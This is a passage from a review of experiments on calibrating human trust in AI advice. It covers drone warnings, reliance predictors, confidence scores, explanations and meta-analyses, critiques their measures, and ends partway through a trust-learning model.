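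Okamura and Yamada tested the warnings online with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint on a road, participants chose whether to let the drone inspect for potholes automatically or to inspect a photograph themselves. The researchers told participants that manual inspection had an average success rate of 75%, and that automatic inspection was very reliable but could vary with the weather. A gauge on the screen always showed the current reliability of automatic inspection. Participants had eight and a half minutes, and the researchers expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds and a manual one 15.

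After some practice, participants visited six checkpoints in fine weather, when the automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, visibility dropped, and the automatic inspection's reliability fell to 50%. Participants' own accuracy stayed at 80% or higher, so they should have switched to manual inspection.

The software warned participants who chose automatic inspection in the storm only if they had also chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. The warning appeared just after they pressed the "Auto" button. Depending on the group, it was a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with eyes or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

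| Group | People | Manual choices, fine weather | Manual choices, storm | d′, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge only | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Gauge and triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Gauge and tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Gauge and cartoon | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |
| Gauge and message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |

With the gauge alone, manual inspection did not rise significantly, even though people could see the weather and hear the thunder. It rose significantly in all four groups with warnings, and most with the written message. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because the word "choice" connected it to what people could do next. The triangle and the cartoon were easy to notice, but that was apparently not enough to make them as effective as the message.

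The d′ in the table measures how well the person and drone together told potholes from undamaged road, not how well people told right advice from wrong. It was significantly higher with the message than with the gauge alone. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups, but each person made only six inspections in the part of the storm that the researchers analysed, so it was a noisy measure. The 12-point difference between the message group and the gauge-only group is also about what their behaviour would predict. People were right on about 86% of manual inspections in the storm, so choosing manual 22% of the time should give an accuracy of

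$$0.22 \times 86\% + 0.78 \times 50\% \approx 58\%,$$

and choosing it 63% of the time should give about 73%.

The best policy in the storm was therefore to inspect everything manually, which would have given an accuracy of about 86%. Participants did not need to work out which automatic results to accept. The experiment tested whether people would respond to a change in conditions, which is easier than adjusting trust for each case.

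The experiment's largest weakness is that 78 of the 194 participants are missing from the results because they flew the drone off the route and did not inspect enough checkpoints in time. If the five groups started out about equal in size, the message group lost around a quarter of its members and the triangle group more than half, so those who remained may not be comparable. The losses do not obviously favour the message, because manual inspection is slower, which left people who followed the warnings less time to spare. But people who can't keep a drone on its route might also react differently to a warning, and the results don't cover them.

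### Calibrating trust or giving advice

The message appeared only when the software rated manual inspection as the better option. Participants could therefore do better by obeying it, without changing their opinion of the drone. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a more general form of this problem. Automation research counts trust as calibrated when a system's trustworthiness causes it, but researchers typically test this by varying trustworthiness and measuring reliance. The drone warning could have changed participants' reliance even if their trust stayed the same.

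Some evidence suggests that people did more than obey the warnings. At the tenth checkpoint, 45% of the message group received a warning, but by the fifteenth only 7% did, so most were choosing manual inspection without a prompt. They may have learned that the drone was unreliable in storms, or only that pressing "Auto" brought up a warning. Switching the warnings off and changing the weather again would help distinguish these explanations.

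*Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) changed the weather more than once but kept the warnings on, which now appeared for under-trust as well as over-trust. Seventy people inspected eight checkpoints in each of three periods. Automatic inspection was right 88% of the time in fine weather and 50% in storms. The table shows how often people chose manual inspection.

| Weather | Display | First period | Second period | Third period |
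|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, storm, fine | Gauge only | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Fine, storm, fine | Gauge and message | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, fine, storm | Gauge only | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, fine, storm | Gauge and message | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The message group used the drone less in storms and more in fine weather, so the message did not simply make people suspicious of automation. The benefit to performance was less clear. In the storm between two fine periods, d′ was only slightly higher with the message (1.25) than without it (1.12). Okamura tested for changes within each group but not for differences between groups, and a significant change in only one group does not establish that the message caused it.

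In Okamura's third experiment, which used a continuous task, 32 people completed a flight along a 10-kilometre course and could take over from the autopilot whenever they liked. The software checked whether the autopilot had been flying for more than half of the last 12 seconds and compared that with whether the autopilot or the person was more accurate in the current weather. Okamura reports that the warnings were effective here too. In a journal article covering both kinds of task, Okamura and Yamada (2020) conclude that warnings improved calibration more than constant transparency did.

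For the flying task, Okamura worded the message indirectly ("Choosing AUTO / MANUAL might not be appropriate") so that people would reconsider their choice and not just obey. But even a polite message like this reveals which option the software rates as better.

A warning based on average skill can also be wrong for a particular person. In a preliminary test, 20 other people flew the course manually in the storm with an average success rate of 80%, compared with 69% for the autopilot. The statistics imply a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. If skill follows a normal curve, roughly three people in ten would fly worse than the autopilot, and the warning would still prompt them to take over.

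If the software can determine which option is better, a designer could also let it assign the task. A warning makes more sense when the person must make the final decision or may have information that the software lacks.

### Why a constant display worked for pilots

Okamura and Yamada see their gauge-only result as a departure from earlier work, including McGuirl and Sarter's and studies of self-driving cars in which a constant display of the car's uncertainty helped drivers keep an appropriate level of trust. But McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment compared an updated display with a fixed overall figure. In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, all participants had the gauge, so it can't show whether having the gauge was better than having none. An updated display may help even if adding a warning may help more.

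The participants' situations also differed. Instructor pilots know how an aircraft should behave, and they could see whether their response to the ice was working. The drone's users never learned whether an inspection was correct, although they could compare the automatic result with the photograph. They also had a reason to prefer automatic inspection because it was faster and they had a time limit.

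Practice may matter most. Okamura and Yamada suggest that people saw the gauge fall but did not yet understand what it meant for the inspections, and that they might have behaved differently in a longer experiment. The gauge-only groups in Okamura's second experiment give this some support. In the group that started with a storm, people chose manual inspection significantly more often in the second storm (63%) than in the first (46%), without any warnings. By then they had done 16 inspections. A timely warning may therefore be most useful to people who have not had time to learn what a constant display means, as in the coalition operations that Tomsett and colleagues consider.

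### What a warning system has to know

Okamura and Yamada could time their warnings well because they controlled the drone's reliability and could assume that people would do better than the drone in a storm. Later systems try to estimate these conditions during use. In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) introduced Pred-RC (Predictive Reliance Calibrator). In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built the CRiDiT framework (Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust) into a chatbot to see how it would behave.

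| System | Needs to know about the agent | Needs to know about the person | Source of the information in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okamura and Yamada's warnings | Its success rate in current conditions | Their success rate at the same task | Reliability set by the researchers, and average human performance |
| Pred-RC | Its chance of success on this input | Their chance of using the agent, with and without a cue | The agent's confidence, and records of 151 earlier users |
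| CRiDiT | Its trustworthiness at this point | Their trust at this point | An observer's judgements, and the person's ratings and choices |

Okamura and Yamada suggest that a real system could calculate the agent's reliability from its sensors and algorithms, and estimate human skill from practice sessions. Unfamiliar inputs are also a problem here, because software that relies on a classifier's confidence would not give a warning when the classifier is confidently wrong. Someone used to timely warnings might even take the lack of a warning to mean that there is no need to check.

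### Pred-RC: predicting whether a cue will help

Fukuchi and Yamada wanted to show fewer cues, because frequent cues can annoy people and a constant display may lose their attention. They also thought that Okamura and Yamada's rule, which counts recent mistakes, leaves out too much. For example, a person who has seen an AI fail on one kind of image may distrust it on similar images but not on others.

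Pred-RC therefore predicts the probability that the person will give the current task to the AI, once with a cue ($r_{with}$) and once without ($r_{without}$). It compares both predictions with p, the AI's probability of success:

$$\Delta_{with} = |r_{with} - p|, \qquad \Delta_{without} = |r_{without} - p|.$$

Pred-RC shows the cue if $\Delta_{without} - \Delta_{with}$ is above a chosen threshold, which means the cue should bring reliance sufficiently closer to the AI's chance of success. In one case from the experiment, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. Pred-RC predicted a 65.7% chance that the participant would use the AI with the cue and a 34.9% chance without it. These were 19.7 and 50.5 percentage points below the AI's chance of success, so Pred-RC showed the cue, and the participant correctly chose the AI.

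Participants had to read distorted letters and digits like those that websites use to keep out bots. They could type the characters themselves or let an AI do it. The AI was right about half the time, but its accuracy ranged from 90% on one style of image to zero on two others. The cue was the AI's confidence. To train the model that predicts people's choices, Fukuchi and Yamada used data from 151 people who had seen cues at random. The model's predictions were 81.6% accurate.

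They then tested Pred-RC on 52 new people and scored how well people's use of the AI matched the cases in which it was right. Scores fell as cues became rarer when the cues appeared at random, but changed little with the number of cues under Pred-RC. The comparison is weaker than a randomized trial because the people who saw random cues were the ones from the earlier data collection. Also, 39 of the 91 people who signed up for the test failed questions about the instructions and did not take part.

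Pred-RC's predictions sometimes failed. One participant watched the AI get three images in a row wrong and then stopped using it. Two images later, Pred-RC still predicted about a 96% chance that they would choose the AI, with or without a cue. It showed no cue, and the participant missed a case that the AI would have got right. Fukuchi and Yamada think Pred-RC had learned to associate that image's blue background with high reliance.

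Pred-RC also has a more basic limitation: it does not account for the person's own skill. People were right on 84.4% of the images they read themselves. If the AI has a 70% chance of success, someone that good should always do the task manually, but Pred-RC is designed to produce a 70% chance that they will use the AI. Okamura and Yamada's rule avoids this mistake by comparing the agent with the person.

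### CRiDiT: measuring the gap during a conversation

CRiDiT keeps two running scores between 0 and 1. One estimates the person's trust, mostly from whether they accept the chatbot's answers and partly from their ratings. The other estimates the chatbot's trustworthiness from evidence about its performance. If trust exceeds trustworthiness by more than a threshold, CRiDiT records over-trust and displays advice to verify the output. If trust is lower by more than the threshold, it records under-trust and displays a message saying that the system generally performs well.

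Ding and colleagues tried it on 15 people doing hiring, financial or legal tasks, for a total of 144 steps. An observer secretly introduced flaws into some answers and entered by hand how serious each one was. This produced the following scores for one person with a legal task, where the threshold was 0.06:

| Step | Event | Trust | Trustworthiness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of the session | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
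| 4 | The person's ratings rise | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | The observer introduces another flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | The trust score reflects the person's reaction | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
| 8 | The observer has the answer corrected | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |

The large gap at step 5 is mostly due to timing. The trustworthiness score falls when the observer enters a flaw, before the person has seen the answer, but the trust score changes only after the person rates the answer. CRiDiT can therefore record over-trust before the person could have noticed anything wrong.

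The starting value for trustworthiness causes another false reading. Ding and colleagues set it to 0.925, the language model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Participants' trust scores started between 0.540 and 0.746, so all 15 sessions were classed as "under-trust" before the chatbot had answered a question. The display rules then called for reassurance, even though some caution towards an untried chatbot was reasonable.

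With the intended thresholds, CRiDiT would have triggered action on 103 of the 144 steps (72%), which is close to a constant display. Ding and colleagues had set the lowest threshold for legal tasks because they considered those tasks the riskiest, but legal tasks triggered action least often (64% of steps) because the gaps there happened to be smaller. A threshold of about 0.15 would have been needed to reduce the overall share to half of the steps. The displayed messages also had little effect. When one appeared alone during over-trust, the trust score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps.

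Correcting the chatbot's answer had a much better record, narrowing the gap on all six occasions when Ding and colleagues observed it during over-trust. But a correction counts as positive evidence, so it automatically raises the trustworthiness score. On three of those six occasions, the person's trust score rose too. The gap narrowed because the trustworthiness score rose, which may be good for the user but doesn't show that anyone became more discerning.

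Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of the design, not of its effect on users. For the next version, they propose leaving the calibration state undefined until there is enough evidence about the current task, and recording what caused each score to change. They also suggest using tasks in which people choose between options of known quality, so that the software can attribute a mistake to the person or the chatbot.

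## Online experiments with confidence scores and explanations

During the storm in Okamura and Yamada's experiment, the same policy was right at every checkpoint. The task in online experiments is usually harder, because people answer a series of questions with an AI's advice and must decide each time whether to accept it. Most participants are crowd workers who earn a few dollars for well under an hour's work, so researchers can afford to compare several displays on hundreds of people.

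### Confidence scores and selective reliance

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 crowd workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight attributes of each person, such as age and occupation. Since they were unlikely to know much about the subject, the screen also showed how many out of ten people with each attribute earned that much. They did 20 practice cases and 40 test cases, gaining 5 cents for each right final answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one.

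In each test case, participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. The researchers varied three things, which made eight groups of nine people:

- Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, worded as "correct N times out of 10". These figures closely matched how often the model was right.
- Half saw the AI's answer before choosing. The others had to hand over the case blind.
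- Half had a model that ignored marital status, and knew that they could see this attribute when the AI could not.

The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so low-confidence cases were more common than usual.

People who saw the AI's confidence scores used its answer more often, and the increase came from cases where its confidence was above 80%. Without the scores, people used its answer about equally often at every confidence level. The scores had the same effect on people who handed cases to the AI without seeing its answer. Knowing that the AI lacked an attribute, marital status, made no difference. This was reasonable, because the model was only about one percentage point less accurate without it.

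Being more selective about when to trust the AI did not make people's final answers more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the AI found the same cases hard. Participants were less accurate than the AI in every confidence band, including the lowest. Each question had only two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the AI disagreed, one of them was right, and in every band it must usually have been the AI. Someone with only the confidence score to go on would therefore have done best by always using the AI's answer. When the AI's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers.

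Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations, on nine new people. A bar chart of Shapley values showed how much each attribute had pushed the prediction up or down. People used the AI's answer about equally often whatever its confidence, as people did without extra information, and their accuracy didn't improve. They could have worked out the AI's confidence by adding up the bars, since a total near zero meant a doubtful prediction. The researchers suspect that people without training in machine learning only checked whether the longest bars made sense. The bar for marital status was often the longest, and marital status seems a sensible reason for predicting a high income whether or not the prediction is right. With nine people in each group, though, the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

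To decide whether to accept an AI's answer, people also have to judge how likely they are to be right themselves, and they often judge this badly. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to calibrate people's self-confidence. Asking people to consider the opposite answer worked, as did giving them feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, but they found considering the opposite more demanding. In another experiment, where people received AI advice, calibrating their self-confidence made them more accurate and less likely to reject the AI's correct answers, but no less likely to accept its wrong ones.

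### Explanations that raise acceptance of right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out a problem with earlier evidence for explanations, listing eight studies in which the AI would have done better alone than it did with a person. In Lai and Tan's fake-review task, for example, people scored 51% alone, the AI scored 87%, and the two together scored 75%. When the AI is that much better than the person, any display that makes people follow its advice more often will raise accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge which answers to trust.

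They therefore chose tasks that people and AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for an LSAT answer.

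With confidence scores alone, people judging beer reviews were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people without AI and 84% for the AI. People with AI advice also beat both people alone and the AI alone on the other two tasks. The confidence scores were informative: the AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews where it was more confident and 18 of the 25 where it was less confident. Suppose that unaided people were equally accurate on both halves. Someone who followed the AI on the confident half and judged the rest alone would expect to get

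$$24 + 0.82 \times 25 = 44.5$$

reviews right out of 50, which is also 89%. The participants may not have used this policy, but the sum shows why confidence scores had more to offer here than in the income task: people could plausibly do better than the AI where it was unsure. However, nobody saw the AI's answer without its confidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the scores.

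Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people who also saw the influential words highlighted scored 88%. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In signal detection terms, the explanations mostly lowered the criterion c, making people more willing to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

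Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Even without help, most people could correctly judge the reviews that the AI got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing it make obvious mistakes taught people to rely on it less.

They also tried an adaptive display, which showed evidence for only the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was high and for the two most likely answers when it was low. People agreed with the AI less often on low-confidence cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Even when people were right to doubt the AI, they still had to find the correct answer themselves. People still liked the adaptive display. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw a version with explanations written by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence.

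Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested explanations that gave a rule sufficient to produce the AI's prediction. Their 300 crowd workers predicted either income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Seeing the AI's predictions improved accuracy on income but not on reoffending, and adding the rule brought no significant further gain on either. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could spot some of its errors, but the explanations did not significantly change this. Only 14 of the 200 people who had AI advice were more accurate than the AI, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanations.

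### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, replied that these results depend on the kind of task. If reading an explanation takes about as much effort as answering the question, people have little reason to use it to check the AI's answer. They argue that people often choose to over-rely on AI, weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

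To test this, they needed a task in which they could vary the effort. Across five studies, they asked 731 crowd workers to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Tracing a path to look for a crossed wall is much easier than solving a maze that size. When the researchers wrote the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), which took much longer to check, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation.

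In a study of 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. The highlighted path helped in this study as well.

In the most striking result, none of the 15 people who saw a display that turned the path blue after it crossed a wall accepted a wrong suggestion. But software that can detect a crossed wall can also reject the path and look for another, so a real maze-solver would not need to ask a person. The ordinary highlighted path is a fairer test, but even there an error in the answer always produced a visible error in the explanation, which is true of few explanations. An image classifier, for example, can highlight a tank's turret and still get the type of tank wrong.

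*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that, in general, an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. Fok, who had also worked on Bansal and colleagues' study, argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. For example, nobody can confirm from a bar chart of attributes that a stranger earned more than $50,000, even if the chart faithfully describes the model.

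### Different results for puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped with one kind of reasoning but not another. Their participants were science and engineering students, who earned 10 shekels for each right answer.

The first of their three studies separated the effect of an answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the influential parts of the image. They could change their answer at each step.

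| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved only the students' accuracy, and the explanation raised only their confidence. Judging the interface by how confident users felt would have meant attributing all of the benefit to the explanation.

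The students knew the AI's approximate past accuracy, which the researchers put at 76%, but this figure was a poor guide to cases where a student's first answer differed from the AI's. The detailed results cover 206 such cases and imply that the AI was right in about 52% of them. Students with the lowest confidence in their first answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those with the highest confidence.

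In the second study, 100 students worked on ten such puzzles each, in five groups of 20. The researchers picked puzzles so that the AI was right on six of the ten, which means that accepting every answer would have scored 60%. Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four groups with it. Those four groups did not differ significantly, whether they saw only the AI's answer or also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option.

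The third study used LSAT questions and ChatGPT-5, and the AI was again right on six out of ten questions. Each group had 20 students.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
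| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here, students who saw the AI's own explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which is what a trust cue should achieve. They were the only group to score higher than the AI. Bansal and colleagues' LSAT result was quite different, although the expert explanations in both experiments came from the same set. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit questions that are themselves written arguments, whereas students have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. Gaps may also be easier to find in a full argument than in Bansal and colleagues' explanations, which were at most two sentences long.

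Each student saw only four wrong answers, so the result depends heavily on how easy those four were to refute. The comparison with probabilities was lopsided because ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers a very high probability. In the visual study, the explanations and probabilities came from different models, so the results don't cleanly separate the effect of the display from the effect of the model.

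### Telling lay users about a model's limitations

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether lay people can better judge an AI that assesses photographs of skin for melanoma if they get information about it before seeing its answers. They divided 418 people, a representative sample of the UK population, into five groups. One group's introduction had no example predictions. Three others included examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fifth included both and also explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's result a lot.

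Each participant then looked at 15 cases from one of five sets. Each case had a melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the model, and a map of the influential regions. For each prediction, participants rated how much they trusted it and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was.

Disclosing the limitation had small and inconsistent effects. People who knew about it differed from the group without examples in how closely their ratings matched the AI's performance, but only in some analyses. Differences on a general questionnaire about trust in the AI disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's existing attitudes. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions made no difference.

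People's calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, though Ventura and colleagues had expected it to. Participants never learned the true diagnoses, so unless they could recognize melanoma themselves, they could not tell which predictions were wrong.

The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust ratings were, while the introduction explained only about 3%. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. Part of the 31% may be arithmetic, because they measured calibration as the gap between a person's ratings and the AI's performance. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70%. People whose AI was right on 11 of 15 cases (73%) are then off by 3 percentage points, and people whose AI was right on eight (53%) are off by 17, even if nobody noticed how good the predictions were. The set of cases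 explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared results using *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

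Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well people and AI did together and whether the AI showed its confidence or explained its answers. Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. In one experiment they describe, the AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81% on the birds alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%.

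They conclude that researchers may want to put less effort into confidence and explanations. That goes further than the evidence, because their analysis compares experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and the two groups also differ in task, participants and AI. An average near zero could also result from opposite effects, such as a benefit in large mazes and harm on beer reviews. The results varied a lot. Only about 2% of the variation came from sampling error, while about 74% came from differences between experiments and 24% from differences between results within the same experiment.

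Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

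The link doesn't show that explanations calibrate trust. If the AI is better than the people, an explanation that makes them accept more of its advice, right or wrong, will also increase their gain over working alone. Bansal and colleagues raised this objection to the early studies. Detecting a benefit from good judgment requires a comparison with the AI working alone, and only 171 of the 1,955 results included its score. The researchers call these analyses exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

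AI advice therefore helps people on average, but the pooled experiments don't establish that adding a confidence score or an explanation helps them choose which advice to take.

### Measures that can't be combined

The results of these experiments are hard to pool, partly because the experiments define success differently. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Wischnewski and colleagues, which found that studies calibrate and measure trust in so many ways that their results are often hard to compare. Ma and colleagues distinguish behavioural measures, which count reliance as appropriate if it rises and falls with the AI's confidence, from outcome measures, which count how often people accept right and wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues' participants were well calibrated on a behavioural measure but were no more accurate as a result.

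The table lists the main measure in five of the experiments and, for each measure, a way a display could improve the score without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Experiment | Main measure | How the score could improve without better judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | How far use of the AI's answer rises with its confidence | People follow a score that says little about accuracy |
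| Bansal and colleagues | Accuracy of final answers | People accept more of everything from an AI that is better than they are |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Share of wrong suggestions accepted | People reject more of everything |
| Cohen and colleagues | Agreement with right answers and correction of wrong ones | Either figure alone can rise if people become more or less compliant |
| Ventura and colleagues | Gap between ratings and the AI's performance | Everyone's ratings move towards the average accuracy |

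Zhang and colleagues guarded against some of these problems by checking their scores against the truth, and Bansal and colleagues did so by using an AI about as good as the participants and reporting results for right and wrong advice separately. But anyone combining the published results has to treat a drop in wrong answers accepted, a smaller gap in ratings and a rise in accuracy as equivalent. If researchers reported d′ and c for each display, readers could compare the displays directly.

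Even good measures of trust may overlap. In the skin experiment, ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so participants barely distinguished them.

### From paid strangers to experts under pressure

Short online tasks isolate the effect of a display well, because researchers can give hundreds of people the same cases and the same AI and change one thing on the screen. Researchers also already know the right answers, which a hospital may not know for months. The results show convincingly that people can read a confidence score and act on it, and that a persuasive explanation can make them accept wrong answers.

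Online experiments provide much less evidence about whether an expert would catch the AI's mistakes, because that depends on what the expert knows. Crowd workers predicting income knew hardly anything that the AI didn't. A radiologist might have the patient's history, so they could benefit from a low-confidence warning that was useless to Zhang and colleagues' participants. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, although the 2024 one found no significant difference. But expertise doesn't guarantee that someone will catch the AI's mistakes. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

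High stakes and time pressure could change the results in opposite directions. The maze workers checked more carefully for 50 cents than for 1 cent, so a doctor with a patient's life at stake might check more carefully still. But a doctor may have far less time, and in the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues and by Haduong and Smith, time pressure increased over-reliance or removed the benefit of explanations. An online task with a small bonus and no deadline doesn't test the effects of high stakes or time pressure.

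The AI's mistakes are also much more common in these experiments than they would be in many workplaces. The students in Cohen and colleagues' experiment saw an AI that was wrong four times out of ten, so they had good reason to stay alert. If a hospital's system were wrong in 2% of cases, a session of 40 cases would contain fewer than one mistake on average, which is too few for a short experiment to study. Staff might go for days without seeing a mistake, and by then they might have stopped noticing a display that kept crowd workers alert for half an hour.

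These experiments also differ from many jobs in the feedback people get. Both Zhang and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, so participants could learn how reliable the confidence scores were. Many professionals find out whether they were right late or never, like the analysts in the coalition Tomsett and colleagues describe.

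## Models of learning: how quickly people work out what a confidence signal is worth

A new user of an AI system has to learn how well its confidence scores predict whether it is right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) measured how quickly people do this when they see the correct answer after every case.

Two hundred people recruited online each did 50 trials. On each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they had judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could beat guessing only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four versions of it.

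| AI's confidence | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with an AI that overstated or understated its confidence as with the standard one. They had also become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more or less willing to say "correct". With the standard AI, they called 90% of right answers correct, up from 72%, and 18% of wrong answers correct, down from 48%. Those averages correspond to a rise in d′, a measure of how well people tell the two apart, from about 0.6 to 2.2.

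People found the reversed signal much harder to learn. In that group, 44% failed to get above 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. The reversed signal was as informative as the others, since a perfect learner could have scored about 97% with any of the four AIs.

### A model with two parameters

Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model that works in *log-odds*. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right, then

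$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The parameter b is baseline trust, which determines how likely a person thinks the AI is to be right when it states 50% confidence. The parameter w is the person's sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value, and someone with a negative w treats higher confidence as a sign that the AI is less likely to be right.

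After each case, the person compares v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both parameters then change in proportion to the prediction error, g − v:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

This is a form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain Pavlovian conditioning. The learning rates, $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$, set the size of each step.

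The model's average estimates of participants' starting values are b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. A stated confidence of 90% then gives log-odds of 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, so people read it as about 89%. If the AI turns out to be wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. With both learning rates at 0.18, b then falls to 0.44 and w to 0.34.

| Stated confidence | Reading before the error | Reading after the error |
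|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| 50% | 64.6% | 60.8% |
| 10% | 28.6% | 42.5% |

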